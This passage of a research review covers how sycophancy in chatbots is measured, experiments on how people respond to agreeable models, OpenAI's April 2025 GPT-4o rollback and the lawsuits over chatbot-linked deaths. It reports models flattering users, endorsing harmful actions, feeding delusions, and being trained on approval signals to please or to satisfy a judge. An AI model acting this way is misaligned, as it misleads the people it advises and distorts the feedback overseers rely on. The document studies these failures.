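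The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. It does support the narrower conclusion that a rater's error rate depends partly on which model they are rating, because the same evaluators, with the same time and pay, accepted 41% of one model's wrong answers and 65% of another's.

There is also a simple reason to expect human evaluation to be weakest where developers have trained a model to please. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 100 flattering replies, of which raters notice 60 and miss 40. Training on the raters' preferences discourages the 60 and does nothing about the 40. If it eliminates 50 of the noticed replies and none of the others, 50 flattering replies remain, and raters with the same blind spots will notice 10 of them. They will report that flattery has fallen by 83%, when it has fallen by half.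 Nothing in this example requires the model to become more cunning. (It can't explain the results in the table, because Wen and colleagues compared false approvals only on questions that both versions got wrong.)

### Agreement that readers notice and don't mind

Evaluators in that experiment at least had a passage or a program to check. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people in conversations about quarrels. They wrote 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, drawing on dictionary definitions and earlier research. Across three studies, 877 people each read one conversation between a chatbot and somebody else and rated how well the statements described the chatbot. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to rate alike, to help reduce the list to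 eight statements in three groups.

| Factor | What the statements describe | Correlation with trust in the chatbot (second study, third study) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to get into the user's good graces | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user | 0.24, 0.25 |

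To validate the scale, Rehani and colleagues compared chatbots told to agree and flatter with chatbots told to challenge the user. In the second study, the agreeable chatbots averaged 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging ones 2.70. In the third study, which used new readers and conversations, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. This shows that the scale tells apart chatbots at these extremes, but not that it could rank two ordinary products.

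Readers in the second study noticed uncritical agreement, rating it at 4.46 for the agreeable chatbots and 2.70 for the challenging ones. This perceived agreement had no detectable relation to trust or to the perceived quality of the information, and was associated with higher ratings for empathy. A developer who relied on ratings like these would have a reason to remove flattery but not uncritical agreement, which experts consider the most sycophantic behaviour. The developer would also have a reason to add excitement, about which the experts were neutral.

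The statements measure only how much a chatbot agrees, so it scores the same whether the user is right or wrong. The correlations near zero may therefore average over welcome and unwelcome agreement. The readers were also outsiders to the conversations, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that people may notice sycophancy less when they are its target. If so, someone other than the user has to check whether the user was right.

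Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do. The overall scores support this, but the excitement scores don't. People in the second study gave the agreeable chatbot only a slightly higher excitement score than the challenging one, 3.93 against 3.51. GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76, and the other two models' scores also differed by about two points. The models rated many more conversations than people did, but that is unlikely to make the gap five times as large. More likely, the models detected flattery in a conversation and then gave it high marks on every factor. If so, a researcher who used them to score the three factors separately would mostly get three measures of the same thing.

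### What a kappa of 0.70 means

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by having people label some of the same replies. Percentage agreement, such as the 92% for Meta's SycoDrift grader, is the simplest result to report, but it can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95% of replies are fine, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect labeller 95% of the time.

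Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction for any number of graders.

Correcting for chance can considerably change how reliable labels appear. When Li and colleagues tested their three-part definition of sycophancy, two of the authors and one outsider independently labelled 48 interactions. Pairs of labellers gave the same final classification 86.1% of the time, but alpha was 0.67. They agreed on whether the user had given a cue 80.6% of the time, but alpha was only 0.46 because chance would have produced about 64% agreement. The condition about what an honest advisor would have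 said had the highest alpha of the three, 0.72, even though it looks the hardest to apply. That is encouraging for the definition, although two of the three labellers had helped write it.

Gupta and colleagues had four annotators label 48 free-text replies from their experiments without seeing the judge's verdicts. Pairs of annotators agreed on 77.6% of them, with an average kappa of 0.63. The researchers then compared the judge with the annotators' majority on 35 replies, after setting aside ten that a length limit had cut short and three that split the annotators evenly. The judge matched the majority on 29 of the 35, or 82.9%, with a kappa of 0.70. The 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 67% to 92%, which is too wide to show that the judge was more reliable than the annotators.

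The comparison also favours the judge, because a majority of annotators makes fewer mistakes than a single annotator. Suppose that annotators answer a yes-or-no question correctly 84% of the time and make their errors independently. Two of them will agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). A majority of three will be right about 93% of the time, and a judge only as accurate as one annotator will agree with that majority about 79% of the time, six points more often than two annotators agree with each other.

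*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses almost the same arithmetic but compares its judge with individual people. The judge agreed with them more often than they agreed with one another, as would happen if the judge were right 93% of the time and each person 84%. A gap of this size is evidence of a better judge when the comparison is with individuals, but an ordinary annotator would show the same gap when compared with a majority.

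A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which examples the researchers use. Pulipaka and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.75 between their sycophancy judge and human labels, compared with 0.60 between people. On held-out examples, the kappa between the judge and human labels was 0.63. The held-out figure is the better guide to new conversations, because developers can adjust a judge's instructions until they fit the examples they have already seen.

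None of these statistics can detect an error that the judge and the annotators share. If both find a warm, one-sided reply convincing, their agreement raises kappa.

### A Gemini model grading Gemini models

A judge from the same family as the models it grades may share their errors, since they may have similar training data and habits. Anthropic, for instance, has used a Claude model to grade Claude's conversations with real users. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to score 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models, including the judge itself. The judge gave its own responses the lowest average sycophancy score of the eight.

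Keough's checks mostly count against this apparent favouritism. DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, rescored 582 of the responses and scored them 0.34 points lower on average on a five-point scale, so the Gemini judge was the stricter of the two. The Gemini judge was also slightly harsher on its own generation than on older ones once Keough allowed for the type of prompt. Strictness changes a ranking only if the judge is stricter with some models than with others, and Keough had only about 54 comparisons for the judge's own responses, too few to rule that out. DeepSeek may also share some of Gemini's blind spots, which agreement between the two wouldn't reveal.

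The human ratings can't settle disputed scores here, because Keough was one of the five raters and three of the others were his relatives. He discloses this and treats the ratings only as a consistency check. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with the raters' scores, at 0.08 to 0.37 depending on the model generation. However, he had chosen responses on which the judge's own repeated votes differed, and these are the hardest to grade.

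A judge's written criteria can introduce bias whatever family the judge comes from. *ELEPHANT*'s validation score penalised warmth, while criteria that asked whether a reply was "supportive" would reward warmth and much of the flattery too. Pulipaka and colleagues try to avoid both problems with a "deletion test". Their judge finds the strongest sentence that gives the user the praise, blame or credit they want, and considers the reply without it. The fault is minor if the recommendation would be the same, and serious if the reader would reach a different conclusion.

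In a reply to the woman whose partner came home late, "you have been remarkably patient" would usually be a minor fault, because the advice still holds without it. "He plainly doesn't respect you" would be a serious one. "The wait sounds miserable" wouldn't count at all, because it neither praises her nor judges her partner. The judge scores warmth separately, based on whether the reply would still address the person who wrote if its kind words were removed. These are good tests, but a judge that finds the flattering conclusion reasonable may still apply them wrongly. Pulipaka and colleagues also advise against training models on the judge's scores, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming less sycophantic.

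A second judge is useful mainly because its disagreements with the first show which replies to check. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, two judges disagreed on 530 replies. The researchers read all of them and classified 520 as sycophantic. A rule that required both judges to flag a reply would have missed all 520. The researchers also read 100 replies on which the judges agreed and overturned 10 that both had passed, so the judges missed cases even when they agreed, at least by the researchers' own standard.

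### Sixty wrong flags in every hundred

The effect of a judge's errors on a reported rate depends on two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of sycophantic replies that the judge flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. Every flag comes from one group or the other, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

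Suppose a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% grades 1,000 replies, of which 40 (4%) are sycophantic. It flags 32 of those 40 and wrongly flags 48 of the other 960. The measured rate is therefore 8%, twice the true rate, and 48 of the 80 flags (60%) are wrong.

If the developer then halves the true rate to 2%, the judge flags 16 of the 20 sycophantic replies and 49 of the 980 acceptable ones, giving a measured rate of 6.5%. The measured rate falls by less than a fifth, even though the true rate fell by half. If the developer eliminated sycophancy, the measured rate would still be 5%.

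The same judge would understate a high rate, reporting 42.5% when the true rate is 50%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 20%, which is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the share of sycophantic replies that the judge misses (5/25). Judge error matters most where sycophancy is rare, so a rate of a few per cent is hard to interpret without the judge's false-positive rate.

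Real judges can be much worse than the invented one. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, reports that its sycophancy judge had a precision of 83% (the share of flags that were right) and a sensitivity of 81% on 50 hand-labelled replies. These figures imply that 31 of the replies were sycophantic and that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable ones, or 26%. Precision is high when most replies deserve a flag. If only 4% of replies were truly sycophantic, such a judge would report about 28%, and nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Because the 26% comes from only 19 replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 49%.

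### How many replies to label by hand

If researchers know the judge's two error rates, they can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the invented judge, (8 − 5)/(80 − 5) gives 4%, and (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) gives 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated judges. To estimate the error rates, researchers label a sample of replies by hand and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. Uncertainty about the error rates carries over into the corrected rate, and dividing by a number smaller than 1 (here 0.75) magnifies it. With 200 randomly chosen replies labelled, the corrected estimate would be 4% plus or minus about 4 points, which is nearly useless.

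A researcher with that many labels could also ignore the judge and count the labelled replies that are sycophantic. Another option is PPI++, which starts from the hand-counted rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all replies and its rate on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in simulations that PPI++ performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges were poor. The table gives the number of hand labels on randomly chosen replies that each method would need to estimate the invented 4% rate to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, if the judge had graded an unlimited number of replies.

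| Method | Hand labels needed |
|---|---|
| Correct the judge's rate with the formula | About 3,550 |
| Count the hand labels and ignore the judge | About 1,475 |
| Adjust the hand-counted rate with PPI++ | About 1,040 |

The judge reduces the labelling needed by only about 30% when used well, and more than doubles it when used with the standard formula. The formula works better when sycophancy is common, and at a true rate of 50% the same judge would give a more precise estimate than hand labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on real comparisons between chatbots and found that none was accurate enough for the corrected rate to give a better estimate than the same number of human labels.

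If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, its false-positive rate cancels out when one model's observed rate is subtracted from the other's. In the example, dividing the observed difference of 1.5 points by 0.75 gives the true difference of 2 points. Fiedler tested whether error rates are the same across models, using exam questions with an answer key. He measured Youden's J, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model. In one comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting J separately for each model.

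Training against sycophancy could itself change a judge's error rates. Suppose the developer's new model is sycophantic just as often as the old one, in 4% of replies, but less blatantly, so that the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%. The judge will then flag 6.4% of replies, almost the same as the 6.5% it would flag if the true rate had halved and its sensitivity had stayed at 80%. The developer could distinguish the two cases only by hand-labeling a fresh set of the new model's replies.

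All these corrections treat the hand labels as correct, so they can't remove a bias that the labellers share with the judge. A partial solution is to write some of the test replies in pairs that differ only in whether they flatter, as Pulipaka and colleagues did when they re-tested *ELEPHANT*. Because the researcher knows which replies were written to flatter, they can measure the error rates of both judges and human raters. Flattery written for a test is probably easier to spot than flattery that occurs naturally, so the sensitivity measured this way is best treated as an upper limit.

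## Experiments on how people respond to agreeable models

Hand labels are expensive, but companies that run chatbots collect user feedback for almost nothing. They record users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two versions of an answer, and whether they come back the next day. If people marked a chatbot down whenever it flattered them into a bad decision, companies could use these records to detect sycophancy without annotators. Researchers can test whether people do this by randomly assigning them to an agreeable or a critical chatbot, then measuring how much they like it and how it affects their judgement.

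### How often models take the user's side

Before running such experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, checked how often 11 models approve of what their users have done. The article appeared in *Science* in March 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier. Of the three sets of prompts, the 3,027 requests for advice and the 2,000 Reddit posts where commenters had blamed the writer are also in *ELEPHANT*. The third set contains 6,560 sentences that mention a harmful act or plan, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

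The action endorsement rate for each set is the number of replies that explicitly approve of the user's action, divided by the number that explicitly approve or disapprove.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate on these posts is 0% by design. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top commenter replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o commended the writer's intention to clean up.

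The rate on the harmful sentences averaged 47%, ranging from 22% for Qwen2.5 7B to 71% for DeepSeek V3. This set has no human replies for comparison. The sentences come from longer posts, and some are hard to judge without that context, such as one in which the writer reveals a name because a friend begged to know it.

### Per cent or percentage points

Cheng and colleagues summarise their comparison by saying that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* accordingly describes a model as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. The figure is a difference in percentage points, and the relative difference is much larger.

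The headline figure of 49% is probably an average gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, the human endorsement rate was 39%, and a relative increase of 49% would bring that to only 58%. An earlier version of the work, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title, lists rates for each model that range from 77% to 94% and average 87%. That average is 48 points above the human rate, or about 2.2 times as high. The gaps on the other two sets were 51 and 47 points, and the average of all three is 49. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase can't be calculated because the human rate was zero.

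However, the 48-point gap excludes replies that took no explicit position, which made up 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Across all replies, the models approved outright in about 25% of cases and people in 12%. The models disapproved in only 3%, compared with 19% for people. A test for excessive praise alone would miss the larger part of this difference, which is that the models hardly ever told users they had done something wrong.

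### Discussing a real quarrel with a biased chatbot

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man at his brother's house for Christmas tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his brother's wife miscarried. Participants read a reply that either cleared or blamed the writer.

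In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

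| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the agreeable reply on feeling in the right (points) | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The tone of the reply didn't significantly affect either outcome, so the reply influenced people through its verdict rather than its warmth. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change how much it swayed them.

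Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. But in the first experiment, participants were told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so their letters mostly restated their ratings and are weak evidence about behaviour.

People nevertheless preferred the agreeable chatbot. In the live chats, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also didn't seem to notice its bias. About 7% of those who talked to the agreeable chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, and 8% said the same of the critical one. Rehani and colleagues' readers had trusted flattering chatbots less, but they hadn't taken part in the conversations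 they judged. The chatbot in this experiment may also have agreed without fawning.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the critical chatbot was told to find the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user described, which made it a contrarian rather than an honest advisor. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some participants were presumably in the right. The results show how differently two biased chatbots can affect people, but not how much of the difference comes from agreement and how much from condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

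The agreeable chatbot was realistic for its time. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations without special instructions, both approved of the user about as often as the agreeable version did. But they were continuing from replies the experimental chatbot had written, which may have made them more agreeable.

### Where the default model falls

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post by Jason Lee (2026), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them. They discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

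People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth. Hall and Hart interpret this as greater cognitive engagement, meaning more effort to reason about the problem and explain it. The default model was similar to the validating chatbot in appeal, enjoyment and engagement.

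A satisfaction survey would therefore have ranked the challenging chatbot last, even though it seemed to make people think hardest. Writing more doesn't necessarily mean thinking harder, because people the chatbot has just contradicted have more to explain and may use the extra words to defend their original position. People can also feel they have learned something without making better decisions, and the experiment didn't measure whether their decisions improved.

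The similarity between the default and validating chatbots is also approximate. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 146 people. The margin of error on a difference between two groups would then be about 0.23 standard deviations, so the default chatbot could have been somewhat less agreeable than the validating one without the experiment detecting it.

### Pleasant words and one-sided facts

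Agreeing with someone can mean telling them their view is understandable, or giving them more reasons to hold it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) separated the two in the last of three experiments on political topics, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments' designs.

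In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which either had no special instructions, validated their views or questioned them. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those that questioned their views had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbots and regarded them as unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. The validating chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

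In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts about the topic, and others only validated the user. The researchers split the disagreeable chatbots the same way. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment.

This makes it hard to detect sycophancy from user satisfaction. If a developer removed the compliments but kept the selective facts, users would enjoy the chatbot less, while its effect on their opinions would stay much the same. If the developer instead removed the selective facts and kept the compliments, enjoyment might not fall at all, even though the more serious problem had been fixed. A more extreme opinion isn't necessarily a less accurate one, since someone who starts out lukewarm about a correct position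 may become both more extreme and better informed. But a chatbot that supplies whichever facts suit the user will push people on opposite sides further apart, and they can't both be getting closer to the truth.

### What a satisfied user tells an auditor

Even a small difference in ratings could determine which version of a chatbot a company chooses. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, users rated the agreeable chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality than the critical one on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the gain is roughly a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the agreeable chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical one about 59% of the time. A company that chose between versions by majority vote would reliably pick the agreeable one, though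 a real side-by-side vote might come out differently because each person would see both replies.

Such votes are common. OpenAI used A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a product, before releasing its most notoriously sycophantic update, and preference datasets consist of comparisons between replies. Retention has the same problem if people act on their stated wish to return. All three measures can rise whether the advice gets better or worse, so a rise alone doesn't show which has happened. For example, if an update corrects some factual errors and also takes the user's side more often, both changes may raise its ratings.

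Ratings are more useful when an auditor already knows which reply is better. When users are mistaken, the auditor could show some of them a tactful correction and others a reply that agrees with the mistake. The difference in average ratings would measure how much the company's approval signal rewards sycophancy. The company could use that difference to judge how far to trust its other ratings, though not to estimate how often the model is sycophantic.

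### Do the effects last, and do people act on them?

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of those three weeks, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. The effects seem to outlast a single conversation, although the results concern feelings and preferences rather than how people's quarrels ended.

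*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, provides the best evidence against expecting sycophantic AI to lead to bad decisions. They gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic: it used flattering language and gave more arguments for whatever the person already favoured. The advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, contrary to the vast majority of predictions in the researchers' expert survey.

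This is compatible with the other experiments if even slanted advice contains something new. Suppose someone has thought of five reasons to quit a job and one reason to stay. A model lists four reasons to quit, all familiar, and two to stay, one of which is new. The advice favours quitting by two to one, but the only new information favours staying. A chatbot instructed to justify everything the user did, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, would be less likely to supply that new reason. So the harm probably depends on whether a model only favours the user's side or leaves out the other side altogether.

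Validation can also be what a person needs, as when the woman whose partner came home late is too upset to consider his side that evening. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they usually get from those close to them. To test whether such support does lasting good, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer and measured loneliness over time. beSpacific reported the result under the title *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

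Not everyone wants to be soothed. In a pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people found an exercise-coaching chatbot more enjoyable and satisfying when it didn't express empathy in every message. In *Substance over Style* (2025), 29.2% of people with at least moderate chatbot experience ranked a directive coach first, while nobody with less experience did. Empathy and directiveness are different from agreement, so these results only suggest that some people want to be challenged. Letting users choose a style would serve those people, but the ones who choose to be challenged may be those who already question themselves.

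### Following both people in the quarrel

A longer study would need an honest advisor as well as an agreeable and a contrarian one. It should also include a default model and a group without a chatbot, because advice that is worse than an honest friend's may still be better than none. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) shows that such a study is feasible. It required participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and varied the topic and whether they typed or spoke. A similar experiment could vary how readily the model agrees.

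Ideally, the researchers would recruit couples or pairs of friends. The second person could give their own account of each conflict, which would help independent readers judge whether the user had been in the wrong, and could later confirm whether an apology followed. The researchers would also need to keep tracking people who stopped using their assigned chatbot. If people annoyed by the honest advisor dropped out of the data, the advisor would look more popular and perhaps more effective than it was.

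Such a study would have to be large unless the rates of real apologies differed as much as the rates in the letters did. With rates of 75% and 50%, as in the letters, about 55 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 30% and 25%, each group would need about 1,250 people.

To find out whether satisfaction ratings can ever reveal sycophancy, the researchers should ask users to rate each conversation twice, right after it ends and again a month later, when they know how things turned out. They could then check which rating better predicts whether the conflict was resolved and whether the other person thought the outcome was fair. If the later rating does, companies could make their surveys more informative by waiting before they ask.

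## Case reports: the GPT-4o update and harms blamed on agreeable chatbots

A company that relies on immediate ratings can release a sycophantic chatbot without meaning to. OpenAI says it did so in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days. It explained the failure almost at once in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in much more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Outsiders can't check either account against the training records, but both contain admissions that a company would have little reason to invent.

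### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

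In the first account, OpenAI blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that it trains models using several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

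Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In a hypothetical example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight of approval would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

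Neither account gives the real weights. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which could have shown how much the thumbs data mattered. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but not broadly. The later experiments with user profiles make it more plausible that memory worsens sycophancy.

### Why the reviews let it through

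| Review | What it examined | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Results generally looked good, and no deployment test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff in use | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
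| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no specific reason, but few of these tests looked for harm to a well-meaning user |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in a small group of users | The users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI also tests for extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, and has people attack its models to find weaknesses, but only for frontier models and risky new products. It had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

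The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating, among other things, to decide whether the training had worked. Training of this kind should raise approval, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The gap in the offline tests is harder to excuse because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made any of that work part of the launch process. Sharma and colleagues had published their tests in 2023. Their challenge test might well have missed this problem, but their feedback test, in which users say whether they like a piece of work, would have had a better chance of catching it.

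That left the expert testers, some of whom were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the good A/B results, and it launched the update because users had reacted well. It now calls this "the wrong call". The testers were right that something was off, but one success doesn't show that their unease reliably predicts problems. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how many of the others had also felt slightly off to someone. If most of them had, overruling the testers was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

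Users may have approved of the model in the test but complained after the launch because a thumbs-up rates one reply, and a pattern across replies can take a weekend to become tiresome. The number of users probably mattered too. If only one user in 10,000 objected enough to complain publicly, a small test would include few or none of them, while 500 million users would include 50,000.

### What OpenAI promised

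In its second account, OpenAI committed itself to six changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- It would in some cases add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
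- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published rules for their behaviour.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI was also adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. In the first account, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities.

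Outsiders can verify only some of OpenAI's promises. OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 and offered preset personalities with it, so it at least partly kept its promises on evaluations and user choice. Outsiders can barely check the most important promise, which was to block launches. A published score doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped the release. The best proof would be an announcement that OpenAI had held back a model that users liked.

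Rewarding long-term satisfaction may also reduce sycophancy less than OpenAI hopes. It should reduce flattery that people tire of, but people who come to rely on a sycophantic chatbot for advice, like those in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, might report being satisfied for months.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, enough users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests are good evidence that people valued GPT-4o, but they don't show whether it was good for them.

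### Deaths, delusions and the courts

The April rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which people kept using for months. The lawsuits against OpenAI therefore mostly concern more than the faulty update.

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations but didn't (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI replied that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

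Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI's account supports a small part of this, since the company admits it discussed the risk before the April update. Its account doesn't show that anyone warned of danger to life, or that there were such warnings when GPT-4o first came out in 2024.

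In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in early August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case, allowing it to run alongside the state one (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

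A California court coordinated 12 of the state cases in February 2026. By July there were about two dozen, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. The litigation was still at an early stage, and Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

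The coordinated cases apply traditional product-liability law to a new technology (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Whether a court treats ChatGPT as a product or a service matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove negligence.

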